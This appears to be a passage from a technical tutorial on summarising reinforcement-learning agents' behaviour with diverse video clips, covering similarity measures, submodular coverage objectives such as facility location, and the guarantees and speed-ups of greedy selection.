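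In the Pac-Man experiments, the starting clips were at least spread out in time. The program accepts the first state and then one every 50 steps until it has five, so the summary starts with steps 1, 51, 101, 151 and 201 of the first game, if the game lasts that long. These five states have no special importance, but every later comparison builds on them.

### Sorting the states first

Huber and colleagues removed the dependence on order by choosing clips offline, from a finished recording of 10,000 steps per agent. They worked this way because their agents used deep neural networks, which take longer to choose each action. The program sorts the states by importance and goes down the list, adding each state to the summary unless it is too similar to one already there, and stops when it has five.

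In the three-state example, suppose any two states less than three units apart count as too similar. The program takes position 1 first because its importance is highest. It skips position 0, which is only one unit away, and takes position 10. The program sorts the states by importance before choosing any, so the order in which the agent met them makes no difference. Huber and colleagues describe their comparison as equivalent to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but as the example shows, the two procedures can choose different states.

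Sorting also fixes the problem of the approaching ghost. The program selects states only after the whole chase is over, so it starts from the peak of 890 instead of the first state that qualifies.

Each of Huber and colleagues' clips shows the chosen state with the ten states before it and the ten after. They required only ten steps between chosen states, so neighbouring clips could overlap. The program therefore compares each candidate with both the chosen states and the surrounding states in existing clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* used the same clip length, interval and budget for its own Pac-Man agents.

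The new difficulty is choosing the cut-off at which two states count as too similar. Huber and colleagues picked 1,000 random states from each recording, measured the distance between every pair, and set the cut-off so that the closest 3% of pairs would count as too similar. They chose 3% after looking at samples and finding no obvious duplicates. At that setting, a state is too similar to about 300 of the 10,000 states in the recording, on average.

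Using a percentage to set the cut-off adapts it to each agent, but can make it too strict. If an agent spends 20% of its time hiding in one corner, pairs of states from that corner make up 4% of all pairs, which is more than the 3% used to set the cut-off. Two slightly different views of the corner may then count as separate scenes.

The offline version also needs the whole recording, which Huber and colleagues found too large to post online. Like HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, it is not guaranteed to find the best set of clips.

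### Clustering the critical states

Huang and colleagues ran each of their simulated highway-driving policies for 10,000 steps and kept the most critical 10% of the states (1,000). They divided these into ten clusters and showed the policy's behaviour in the most critical state of each.

The clustering method, *k-means*, starts with ten centre points, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Huang and colleagues used k-means++, which spreads out the starting centres. With two clusters, the three-state example has positions 0 and 1 in one cluster and position 10 in the other. The most important states in these clusters are 1 and 10, which Huber and colleagues' method also chooses.

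On real recordings, the two methods can differ because of the 10% limit. If narrow escapes from ghosts fill the top 1,000 places, all ten clusters will contain escapes, however varied the rest of the game is. In the example, position 10 might have fallen outside the top 10%. Huber and colleagues' program has no such limit and goes down the list until it finds five states that differ enough. This prevents repetition better, but if the program counts too many states as "too similar", it could show an unimportant one, such as an empty corridor.

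Ten clusters do not always correspond to ten scenes, either. K-means groups states so that they are close to their cluster's centre, and common states have more influence because there are more of them. It may split a frequent, varied scene into several clusters while putting two rare scenes into one. The summary shows only the top state of each cluster, so it would then omit one of the rare scenes.

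### What counts as the same scene

All three methods for avoiding repetition need a way to measure how different two states are. Huber and colleagues compared the raw images. Their agents received the last four frames of the game in grey, each 84 by 84 pixels, so a state is a list of 28,224 numbers. The distance between two states is the Euclidean distance,

$$d(s,s')=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2},$$

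where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ in each state.

This treats two states as the same scene if their pictures nearly match. The trouble is that every pixel counts equally, whether or not it matters to the game. Suppose a ghost covers 36 pixels and a pellet covers two, and that each changed pixel differs by 100 units of brightness. Moving the ghost from Pac-Man's left to his right changes 72 pixels in each of the four frames, for a distance of about 1,700. Removing 100 pellets from the far side of the maze changes 200 pixels per frame, for a distance of about 2,830. By this measure, the same escape early and late in a game looks less alike than two situations in which Pac-Man must run in opposite directions. (The numbers are invented, but large, irrelevant changes will outweigh small, decisive ones in any game with a busy background.)

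*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) gives an example from *Seaquest*, a submarine game. An agent that surfaces with a rescued diver on board refills its air supply, but an agent that surfaces without one loses a life. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board, so a pixel comparison could easily discard one of the two situations as a repeat.

Huang and colleagues instead compared the activity of the network's last hidden layer, the final set of numbers that it computes before its output. In a deep Q-network, each action value is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. If $h(s)$ is the list of numbers for state $s$ and $w_a$ is the list of weights for action $a$, then

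$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|\le \lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert h(s)-h(s')\rVert.$$

Two states that are close together in the last layer must therefore have similar action values. Huang and colleagues' networks output a distribution over steering commands instead of action values, but the same principle applies. States count as one scene if the network represents them almost identically just before it chooses an action.

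In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recorded the network's last layer during two hours of *Space Invaders* and mapped the states in two dimensions. Similar-looking screens mostly ended up close together, but so did some that looked different because only one of them had the orange bunkers. The network's predictions for these screens were about the same, since the bunkers matter little near the end of a level. A summary that compares states by their pixels might show both screens, while one that uses the last layer would probably treat them as the same. In *Seaquest*, Zahavy and colleagues found that states with a diver on board formed their own clusters, a distinction that a pixel comparison could miss.

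The last layer still separates some scenes that a viewer would call the same. When Zahavy and colleagues mapped 120,000 states of a Pac-Man agent, the clusters differed in how many pellets were left and where Pac-Man was. An early and a late escape from the same corner could therefore still take up two clips. They also found that networks for several Atari games used the score display in their predictions, so a different score might be enough to move two identical escapes apart. (Maps of this kind distort distances, so they are only rough evidence of what k-means would do with the original numbers.)

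A more serious problem is that the last layer reflects the agent's mistakes. The *Seaquest* agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. If its network represents the two alike, a summary based on the last layer may show the agent shooting an enemy and leave out a scene of it shooting a diver as a repeat. The viewer would then miss a confusion that the summary should reveal. Comparing pixels is safer for finding this kind of error because they don't depend on what the agent has learned.

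A third option is to describe each state with a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest ghost and whether that ghost is edible. Amir and Amir suggest comparing states described this way by Euclidean distance. If the features leave out the number of pellets, early and late escapes count as the same scene. Someone has to choose the features for every new task and put them on comparable scales, because otherwise a distance that runs from 0 to 200 would outweigh a yes-or-no feature.

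All of these measures compare single states, but viewers watch clips. Pac-Man may escape from a corner in one game and die there in the next because a ghost turned the other way. The states chosen from the two games could be identical, so any of the measures would discard one of the clips, although a viewer would learn a lot from seeing both. Amir and Amir suggest measuring diversity over complete clips instead.

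## Coverage objectives and why they are submodular

The methods described so far follow a procedure to avoid repetition, but they don't score the set of states as a whole, so there is no way to tell whether a different set would have been better. A coverage objective provides that score by measuring how much of the agent's behaviour is represented by at least one clip in the summary. The usual coverage objectives are *submodular*, which roughly means that a clip adds less to a summary that already contains more. This fits the intuition that a viewer learns less from a fifth escape from the same corner than from the first. Submodularity also makes good summaries much easier to find.

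### Scores for whole summaries

A *set function* $f$ assigns a number to every subset of a collection. Here the collection is the candidate clips, and $f(S)$ is the worth of the summary $S$. For the 9,961 clips in a 10,000-step trace, $f$ has $2^{9961}$ values, one for each possible summary of any size. That is too many to list, so $f$ has to be defined by a formula.

The *marginal gain* of a clip $x$ is the amount it adds to a summary:

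$$f(x\mid S)=f(S\cup\{x\})-f(S).$$

Three properties of set functions depend on how this gain behaves:

- $f$ is *monotone* if $f(A)\le f(B)$ whenever $A\subseteq B$, so that adding a clip never lowers the score.
- $f$ is *modular*, like a plain sum of importance scores, if each clip's gain is the same whatever else is in the summary.
- $f$ is *submodular* if a clip's gain never rises as the summary grows. For every $A\subseteq B$ and every clip $x$ outside $B$,

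$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B).$$

A submodular function need not be monotone, because a gain that keeps shrinking can fall below zero.

Suppose six situations occur in a trace, such as a ghost closing in from behind or a power pellet within reach, and there are four candidate clips:

| Clip | Situations it shows | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| W | 1, 2, 3 | 9 |
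| Y | 1, 2, 5 | 6 |
| Z | 3, 4, 6 | 5 |

With a budget of two, selecting by importance alone gives X and W, whose scores total 19. But X already shows every situation in W, so the viewer sees only four of the six situations. Y and Z together show all six, even though they have the two lowest scores.

Now let $f(S)$ be the number of situations that summary $S$ shows. Adding X to an empty summary reduces W's marginal gain from 3 to 0 and the gains of Y and Z from 3 to 1. After X, ranking by importance would add W next, while ranking by coverage gain puts W last. Greedy selection starts with X because X shows the most situations, but the best pair is Y and Z, so the greedy summary shows five situations instead of six.

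Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, define submodularity with a different inequality:

$$f(S)+f(T)\ge f(S\cup T)+f(S\cap T).$$

For $S=\{X\}$ and $T=\{W\}$, the left side is $4+3$ and the right side is $4+0$. The two definitions are equivalent. Setting $S=A\cup\{x\}$ and $T=B$ makes the union $B\cup\{x\}$ and the intersection $A$, and rearranging gives the inequality for marginal gains. For the converse, suppose we add the clips that are in $S$ but not in $T$ one at a time, both to $S\cap T$ and to $T$. Each clip adds at least as much value to the first set as to the second, because the first is always a subset of the second. Summing the gains gives $f(S)-f(S\cap T)\ge f(S\cup T)-f(T)$.

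The assumption that viewers get diminishing gains from clips can be false. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives the example that coffee and tea can replace each other, but milk is worth more to someone who already has coffee. Clips can also complement each other. An escape from a corner and a death in the same corner together show which turn by the ghost the agent can't handle. Neither clip shows this alone, so each is worth more with the other. A submodular objective can't represent this increase in value. One workaround is to treat the pair as a single candidate that takes up two places in the budget.

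### Weighted set coverage

Some situations deserve more attention than others. Let $C(s)$ be the set of situations that clip $s$ shows, and give each situation $u$ a weight $w(u)\ge 0$. The *weighted coverage* of a summary is the total weight of the situations it shows:

$$f(S)=\sum_{u\,\in\,\bigcup_{s\in S}C(s)}w(u).$$

This function is submodular. Adding $x$ to a summary gains the total weight of the situations in $C(x)$ that the summary doesn't yet show. If $A\subseteq B$, then $B$ shows everything that $A$ shows, so any situation that is new to $B$ is also new to $A$. Since no weight is negative, $x$ gains at least as much when added to $A$ as when added to $B$. The gain is also never negative, so the function is monotone.

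A negative weight would break both properties. If a situation had a weight of −5, the first clip to show it would lower the score by 5 and the next would change nothing, so the gain would rise from −5 to 0. The three gaps between action values can serve as weights because they are never negative. The state value $V(s)$ can be negative, so using it would require adding a constant first.

Under this objective, a second clip of the same situation is worth nothing. That is too strict for a viewer who wants to know whether the agent escapes reliably. One fix is to count each situation up to a limit, for example by giving credit for the first two clips that show it and none after that. The gain still never rises, so the objective stays submodular. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward of this form in a game where an agent collects items from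 several groups and earns nothing for exceeding a group's quota. (They use submodular rewards to train agents, which is a separate problem from summarising them.)

Bilmes describes a softer version, *probabilistic coverage*, in which each clip has some probability of containing a situation. The situation's contribution is the probability that at least one clip in the summary contains it:

$$f_u(S)=1-\prod_{s\in S}\big(1-p_{u,s}\big).$$

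The same formula could describe viewers who sometimes miss things. If a viewer has a 60% chance of noticing a situation in each clip, independently, the chance of noticing it at least once is 60% with one clip, 84% with two and 93.6% with three. The second clip adds 24 percentage points, less than half of what the first adds.

The difficult part is choosing the list of situations. If the list for *Seaquest* doesn't separate "surfacing with a diver" from "surfacing without one", a summary can get the maximum coverage score while leaving one of them out.

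### Facility location

Another objective needs no list of situations, only a measure of how similar two states are. It is called *facility location* because it also describes where to open warehouses so that every client has a good one to use. In a summary, the clients are the states that the agent visited and the warehouses are the chosen states. Each visited state $v$ counts according to its greatest similarity to any chosen state:

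$$f(S)=\sum_{v} w(v)\,\max_{s\in S}\operatorname{sim}(v,s),$$

where neither the weights nor the similarities are negative, and the empty summary scores zero.

To see why this is submodular, let $m_S(v)$ be the greatest similarity between $v$ and the states in $S$. Adding $x$ raises the contribution of $v$ by

$$w(v)\,\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sim}(v,x)-m_S(v)\big).$$

If $A\subseteq B$, then $m_A(v)\le m_B(v)$, because $B$ contains every match that $A$ does. Adding a state to both sets therefore increases $m_B(v)$ by no more than it increases $m_A(v)$. This holds for every $v$, so it holds for the sum, and the function is submodular. It is also monotone, because no increase is negative. If every similarity is 0 or 1, a visited state counts in full once one chosen state matches it, and facility location becomes weighted set coverage.

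The three states used earlier to test HIGHLIGHTS-DIV were at positions 0, 1 and 10, with importance 5, 6 and 4. Let $\operatorname{sim}(v,s)=e^{-d(v,s)}$, where $d$ is the distance between positions, and let each state's weight be its importance. The pair at 1 and 10 scores 11.84, the pair at 0 and 10 scores 11.21, and the pair at 0 and 1 scores 11.00. The best pair shows both scenes and uses the more important of the two near-duplicates. The order in which the agent met the states doesn't affect the scores, because the formula doesn't include it.

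Bilmes used the same similarity function to choose 10 of 1,000 points scattered over a plane. The chosen points spread across the whole area, while random sets of ten missed large regions and sometimes contained points right next to each other.

The scale of the distances needs care, however. In the earlier example of ghosts and pellets, the pixel distances were about 1,700 and 2,830. For distances that large, $e^{-d}$ is practically zero, so each state represents only itself and the objective reduces to

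$$f(S)\approx\sum_{s\in S}w(s).$$

With importance as the weight, this is the modular objective that filled the summary with five escapes. Dividing the distances by 1,000 gives more useful similarities of 0.18 and 0.06. Dividing them by a million makes all states look almost identical, so a single clip appears to represent the whole trace. Facility location has no cut-off like the one Huber and colleagues had to choose, but someone still has to choose how to scale the distances.

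Facility location can also miss isolated events. *Vis-DSS* (2018), which describes a toolkit for summarising image collections, compares three kinds of objective on the same pictures. An objective favouring the most different images selected one with a hand over the camera. Facility location left that image out and selected a typical image from each cluster, while a coverage objective included all the listed concepts, such as cars and beaches. Leaving out the hand does no harm in a photo album, but an agent's isolated event might be its only crash.

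### Weighting by frequency or by importance

The weights in both objectives determine what the summary represents. If $w(v)$ is the number of times the agent visited state $v$, the summary shows what the agent usually does. With these weights, the facility-location score divided by the length of the trace is the average similarity between a step in the trace and its closest match in the summary. If $w(v)$ is the state's importance, the summary concentrates on high-stakes decisions, even rare ones.

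Suppose an agent spends 8,000 of its 10,000 steps in a corridor state with an importance of 10, and 50 steps at a junction beside a ghost with an importance of 890. The corridor counts 160 times as much as the junction if states are weighted by frequency, but the junction counts 89 times as much if they are weighted by importance.

The two are easy to mix by accident. If the sum runs over every step of the trace instead of every distinct state, each state counts once per visit. With importance as the weight, the corridor then contributes up to $8{,}000\times10=80{,}000$ and the junction only $50\times890=44{,}500$, so the corridor comes first again. This sum measures how much is at stake over the whole trace, which may be what a viewer wants, but the choice should be deliberate.

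Importance weights also undervalue any state that the importance score undervalues. A hopeless trap between two ghosts has a weight of zero, so representing it does not raise a summary's coverage value, even if the agent falls into the same trap in every game.

### Relevance minus similarity

A more direct way to discourage repetition is to add up the clips' separate scores and subtract a penalty for each pair of similar clips:

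$$f(S)=\sum_{s\in S}r(s)-\lambda\sum_{\{s,t\}\subseteq S}\operatorname{sim}(s,t).$$

Here $r(s)$ is the clip's *relevance*, which could be its importance, and $\lambda\ge0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The marginal gain of $x$ is

$$f(x\mid S)=r(x)-\lambda\sum_{s\in S}\operatorname{sim}(x,s).$$

The penalty for adding a clip never falls as the summary grows, so the clip's gain never rises and the objective is submodular. It need not be monotone. In the six-situation example, let relevance be importance, let the similarity of two clips be the number of situations they share, and set $\lambda=4$. X alone scores 10. Adding W adds 9 for importance and subtracts $4\times3=12$ for overlap, so the score drops to 7. The best pair is Y and Z, which share no situations and score 11. All four clips together score −10, which is lower than the empty summary's score of 0.

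The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$, the best pair is again X and W, which scores 13 points, while Y and Z score 11.

This objective also ignores most of the trace. Two clips avoid the penalty if they differ from each other, whether or not they resemble anything else the agent did. Bilmes describes a version that addresses this by defining a state's relevance as its total similarity to everything in the collection. One form adds up the similarities between the chosen items and those left out, so a summary containing the entire trace scores zero.

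A related method from text retrieval, maximum marginal relevance, subtracts only the new item's greatest similarity to any item already chosen. Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, point out that this gain also diminishes, since the greatest similarity can only rise as the set grows. They conclude that a set function with these gains would be submodular but not monotone. However, no such set function exists in general, because the total depends on the order of selection. Suppose clips $a$ and $b$ have a similarity of 0.9, $b$ and $c$ have 0.2, and $a$ and $c$ have 0.1. Choosing them in the order $a,b,c$ subtracts 0, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 1.1, while the order $a,c,b$ subtracts 0, 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 1.0. Subtracting every pairwise similarity gives the same total in any order.

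### Combining importance with coverage

A designer who wants both importance and coverage can add them together. If $f$ and $g$ are submodular and $\alpha,\beta\ge0$, then $h=\alpha f+\beta g$ is submodular as well, because its marginal gain is

$$h(x\mid S)=\alpha f(x\mid S)+\beta g(x\mid S),$$

and neither part can rise as $S$ grows. The sum is also monotone if both parts are. The multipliers must not be negative, because a negative one would turn a falling gain into a rising one.

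Importance is modular, which makes it submodular too, so the following objective is allowed:

$$h(S)=\sum_{s\in S}I(s)+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of situations shown}).$$

In the example, X and W score $19+4\lambda$, X and Y score $16+5\lambda$, and Y and Z score $11+6\lambda$. No other pair ever beats all three. X and W score highest if $\lambda$ is below 3, X and Y if it is between 3 and 5, and Y and Z if it is above 5. So $\lambda$ is the amount of importance the designer would give up to show one more situation. Like the threshold for critical states, it depends on the scale of the rewards.

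If importance is added to the coverage score as a separate term, a fifth escape from the same corner still adds its full importance of 870, which may outweigh the coverage gained from a new scene. Using importance to weight each situation inside the coverage objective avoids this, because a situation's importance then counts only once, however many clips show it.

Lin and Bilmes propose an objective between these extremes. They divide the items into clusters, add up the rewards of the chosen items in each cluster, and sum the square roots of these totals. Because the square root flattens out as a cluster's total grows, each further item from the same cluster tends to add less. The first item chosen from a cluster adds the full square root of its reward.

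In the earlier example, suppose the five escapes (with scores from 890 down to 870) are in one cluster and the hunt (400) is in another. The first escape adds $\sqrt{890}\approx29.8$. A second would add only 12.3, while the hunt adds 20, so the hunt is the better second choice. The best summary of five contains four escapes and the hunt, and scores 79.4, compared with 66.3 for five escapes. This seems a reasonable compromise for a viewer who wants evidence of reliability but shouldn't miss the hunt.

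If the viewer has already seen a set of clips $B$ in an earlier session, the value of a new summary $S$ is $f(S\cup B)-f(B)$, which Dutta and colleagues note is also submodular in $S$. For example, a viewer who has watched X would gain nothing from W but would see one new situation in each of Y and Z.

### From sentences and documents to agents

Coverage objectives were used to summarise documents before anyone applied them to agents. An *extractive* summary of news articles consists of sentences copied from them, so choosing sentences is much like choosing clips. Lin and Bilmes showed that several established methods already maximised submodular functions, although the papers describing those methods didn't mention it. Some of these methods gave each concept in the articles a credit and maximised the total credit of the concepts in the summary, which is weighted set coverage. The budget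 was usually a limit on the summary's total number of words. For clips of different lengths, it could be a limit on total viewing time.

Lin and Bilmes wanted to keep their own objective monotone, because the standard guarantee for greedy selection requires it. They therefore rewarded diversity with the square roots instead of penalising similarity. For coverage, they measured how similar the summary was to each sentence in the articles, but capped the credit from any one sentence. Once the summary represented a sentence well enough to reach the cap, adding more sentences like it earned no further credit for covering that sentence.

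They tested this on 50 groups of ten news articles from a 2004 competition. The measure was ROUGE-1, which compares the words in a summary with those in summaries written by people:

| Objective | ROUGE-1 F-measure (%) |
|---|---|
| Total similarity, no cap | 32.44 |
| Total similarity with a cap | 38.65 |
| Diversity reward only | 37.81 |
| Capped similarity plus diversity reward | 38.90 |
| Best competition entry | 37.94 |

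The uncapped objective is modular because it adds up each sentence's similarity to the whole collection, so maximising it can select the same content repeatedly. Adding the cap alone raised the score by more than six points. However, the test favours coverage, because ROUGE counts a word only up to the number of times it appears in a human summary, so repetition adds little to the score. Lin and Bilmes prove that ROUGE is itself a monotone submodular function.

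Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, applied coverage to explanations of machine-learning models. Their method LIME explains a single prediction by finding the features that influenced it most, such as words in a document. Since a person can read only a few of these explanations, a second method, SP-LIME, chooses which ones to show. It gives each feature $j$ a global importance,

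$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the feature's weight in the explanation of example $i$. It then looks for a set of at most $B$ examples that maximises the total importance of the features appearing in at least one of their explanations. This is weighted set coverage with features in place of situations, and $B$ is the budget.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with five documents and five words. After the second document is in the set, the third adds nothing because its explanation contains only words the viewer has already seen. The fifth contains entirely new words, so SP-LIME picks it, and the second and fifth documents together cover every word except one. Coverage is all or nothing, so a word with a tiny weight in one explanation counts as fully covered. Similarly, a ghost that appears briefly at the edge of a clip might count as a "ghost situation".

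In one study, participants had to choose the better of two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One classifier had learned from misleading details such as email headers. It scored higher than the other on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new set of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). With LIME explanations of randomly chosen examples, 75% of participants chose the better classifier, and a larger share did so with examples selected by SP-LIME. This is evidence that covering more features helps people judge a classifier, but a document is much easier to take in than 40 steps of play.

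SP-LIME can require a lot of computation because it needs a LIME explanation for every example before it can choose any, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) identifies as a major drawback. Ribeiro and colleagues report about ten minutes per explanation for a large image classifier, so explaining 10,000 images one at a time would take about 69 days. Covering situations in a trace takes less computation if a program can recognise them directly. Facility location over 10,000 states needs up to 100 million similarities, but each is quick to calculate.

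The best-known methods for summarising agents have no explicit coverage objective. HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, both by Amir and Amir, and Huber and colleagues' offline version all score states separately. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and the offline version handle diversity through rules for replacing or rejecting states. *I Don't Think So* defines a summary as the set of $k$ trajectories that maximises an importance function, but that function scores individual state-action pairs, so the definition has no term for the set's overall coverage.

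Huang and colleagues come closer to a coverage objective, though they don't state one. Their summary has perfect coverage if we treat their ten clusters as the situations to be covered, but this excludes the less critical 90% of the recording.

Two methods make the connection more directly. Lage and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to cover the constraints that an agent's behaviour places on its possible rewards. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) state an objective for choosing an agent's intermediate goals and prove that it is submodular. This objective is relevance minus a pairwise penalty, so it does not measure coverage and need not be monotone.

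## What greedy selection guarantees and when the guarantee fails

Greedy selection builds a summary without scoring every possible set of clips. Starting with an empty summary, it repeatedly adds the clip with the largest marginal gain and recalculates the gains of the remaining clips until the summary has $k$ clips. With 9,961 candidates and a budget of five, this takes just under 50,000 gain calculations. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the result scores at least 63% of the highest possible score if the objective and the budget meet certain conditions.

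### Closing the gap to the best summary

Let $S_t$ be the greedy summary after $t$ steps, and let $S^*$ be the best summary of $k$ clips. In the proof, as Dutta and colleagues present it, we consider adding every clip in $S^*$ to $S_t$.

1. The combined set would score at least as much as $S^*$, because adding clips never lowers a monotone objective.
2. The clips from $S^*$ would add no more than the sum of their separate gains, because the objective is submodular.
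3. There are at most $k$ of these clips, and none has a larger gain than the clip that greedy selection adds next.

In symbols,

$$f(S^*)-f(S_t)\;\le\;f(S_t\cup S^*)-f(S_t)\;\le\sum_{x\in S^*\setminus S_t}f(x\mid S_t)\;\le\;k\,\big(f(S_{t+1})-f(S_t)\big).$$

Each new clip therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best score. The empty summary scores zero, so the gap starts at $f(S^*)$, and after $k$ steps

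$$f(S_k)\ge\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1k\big)^k\Big)f(S^*).$$

With a budget of five, each step leaves at most 80% of the remaining gap between the summary's score and the best score. Five steps leave at most $0.8^5\approx32.8\%$ of the original gap, so the greedy summary reaches at least 67.2% of the best score. The guarantee is 75% for a budget of two and 65.1% for ten, and it never falls below $1-1/e\approx63.2\%$.

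In the six-situation example, with a budget of two, each clip greedy selection adds is guaranteed to close at least half of the remaining gap to the best score. X closes two-thirds of the gap, and Y (or Z, which ties) closes half of what is left. The greedy summary reaches 83% of the best score, above the guaranteed 75%.

Greedy selection can do as badly as the guarantee allows. Suppose the program must choose two of three clips, which show situations {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 3}. All three tie at the first step. If the program picks {1, 3}, either remaining clip adds only one situation, so the summary shows three situations instead of the four shown by the best pair.

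The proof also covers summaries of other lengths. After $t$ steps, the greedy summary has at least $1-(1-1/k)^t$ of the best score for $k$ clips, so ten greedy clips score at least 89% as high as the best five. Because the program adds clips one at a time, a viewer who stops after three has watched the three-clip greedy summary, which scores at least 70.4% as high as the best three clips.

For a particular recording, the second line of the proof often gives a better guarantee. The best score can't exceed the greedy score plus the $k$ largest gains still available. After X and Y, the remaining gains are 1 for Z and 0 for W, so no pair can score more than $5+1+0=6$. The greedy summary's score of 5 is therefore at least 83% of the best score. We can calculate this without finding the best pair.

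Measuring how much the clips overlap can give a stronger guarantee. *Curvature*, $c$, is the largest share of its stand-alone value that any clip loses when the summary already contains all the others. Dutta and colleagues give the guarantee as $(1-e^{-c})/c$. W adds nothing once X is in the summary, so $c=1$ and the guarantee is the usual 63%. If the summary's value is instead the number of situations shown plus each clip's importance, with $\lambda=1$, X is worth 14 alone and still adds its importance of 10 when the other clips are there. No clip loses a larger share, so $c=4/14$ and the guarantee rises to 87%.

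### Limits other than the number of clips

The guarantee requires a monotone, submodular objective that gives the empty summary a score of zero. It also requires that the only limit on the summary is the number of clips. This last condition fails if clips have different lengths and the limit is on total viewing time.

Suppose the viewer has 100 seconds. One 100-second clip shows ten situations, and ten 10-second clips show nine each, with no overlap. Greedy selection takes the long clip because it has the largest gain, so the summary shows ten situations instead of 90. Dividing each gain by the clip's length fixes this case but not others. If a one-second clip shows one situation and a 100-second clip shows 90, greedy selection takes the short clip first because it has the better ratio, and the long one no longer fits.

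A simple remedy is to run greedy selection by gain per second, compare the result with the best single clip, and keep the better of the two. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β\*≈0.42944* (2026) proves that this method always achieves at least about 43% of the best possible score, and that this bound cannot be improved. Dutta and colleagues describe a slower method that restores the 63% guarantee by trying every possible starting set of up to three clips. It needs on the order of $n^5$ evaluations for $n$ candidates, or about $10^{20}$ for the 9,961 clips.

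A limit per group is easier to handle. If the summary may include only one clip from each game, greedy selection still reaches at least half of the best score. It falls short when it uses a game's only place on the wrong clip. For example, the first game might offer an escape or a hunt, and the second only a hunt. If the program takes the hunt from the first game, the second can add nothing new.

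Requiring the chosen states to form a single route through the environment is much harder. A designer might want this to plan one demonstration that shows as many situations as possible. Prajapat and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score for this problem, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. (Choosing one unbroken stretch of a finished recording is easy, because a program can simply try them all.)

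### Why no efficient algorithm does better in general

Feige (1998) proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can improve on the greedy guarantee of $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum coverage by any fixed margin, however small. This result applies to the original problem, which limits only the number of clips. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

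Feige's proof uses collections of sets for which it is hard to tell two cases apart. In one case, $k$ disjoint sets cover everything. In the other, the sets overlap roughly as random sets would, so each new set covers about $1/k$ of what is left, and $k$ sets leave about $1/e$ uncovered. An algorithm that reliably beat 63% could tell the cases apart and so solve an NP-hard problem.

This result concerns budgets that can grow with the problem. For a small fixed budget, more computation does buy a better guarantee. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied a method that tries every starting set of $q$ items and completes each one greedily. For a budget of five and about 10,000 candidates, their formula gives:

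| Clips chosen by trying every set | Guaranteed share of the best score | Calculations, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary greedy) | 67.2% | $10^4$ |
| 1 | 74.7% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 82.2% | $10^{12}$ |
| 3 | 90.0% | $10^{16}$ |
| 4 | 100% | $10^{20}$ |

They also proved that no algorithm limited to the same order of computation can give a better guarantee. Trying every first clip seems feasible if gains are quick to calculate, but the options in the later rows soon require too much computation.

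If an inspector wants the shortest summary that shows every situation, greedy selection may need about $\ln n$ times as many clips as that summary, where $n$ is the number of situations. For 100 situations, that is about 4.6 times as many. Feige also proved that efficient algorithms can't improve on this factor by any fixed percentage, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Faster selection from long recordings

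Most of the 50,000 gain calculations are unnecessary. A clip's gain never rises as the summary grows, so a gain calculated earlier is an upper limit on the current one. *Lazy evaluation*, which Minoux published in 1978, uses this limit to skip calculations. The program sorts the clips by their last known gains and, at each step, recalculates only the top clip's gain. If the new gain is at least as high as the next clip's old gain, the program adds the top clip to the summary. Otherwise, it moves that clip down the list and tries the next one.

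Suppose the program uses the square-root objective from Lin and Bilmes, with five escapes in one cluster and a hunt in another. After it picks the first escape, the other four top the list with old gains of more than 29. The program recalculates these gains, and they drop to about 12. The hunt is now at the top, and its recalculated gain is still 20, so the program adds it after five calculations. It doesn't need to recalculate the gains of the thousands of corridor clips whose old gains were below 20.

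Dutta and colleagues note that lazy evaluation returns the same summary as ordinary greedy selection, if both break ties the same way, and is often orders of magnitude faster. In the worst case, it saves no computation. If the objective isn't submodular, a gain computed earlier may be too low, and lazy evaluation could miss a clip whose gain has since risen.

*Stochastic greedy* saves time by considering only a random sample of $(n/k)\ln(1/\epsilon)$ clips at each step. Its expected score is at least $1-1/e-\epsilon$ of the best. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the guarantee drops to 53%, and the method needs about 23,000 calculations for a budget of either five or 100. Ordinary greedy selection needs about 50,000 for a budget of five, so the saving isn't worth the weaker guarantee, but it needs nearly a million for a budget of 100.

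Both methods need access to the whole recording. *Streaming Submodular Maximization* (2014), by Badanidiyuru and colleagues, introduced Sieve-Streaming, which passes through the data once and uses memory that doesn't depend on the recording's length. In experiments on millions of data points, it ran about 100 times faster than earlier methods and achieved practically the same scores.

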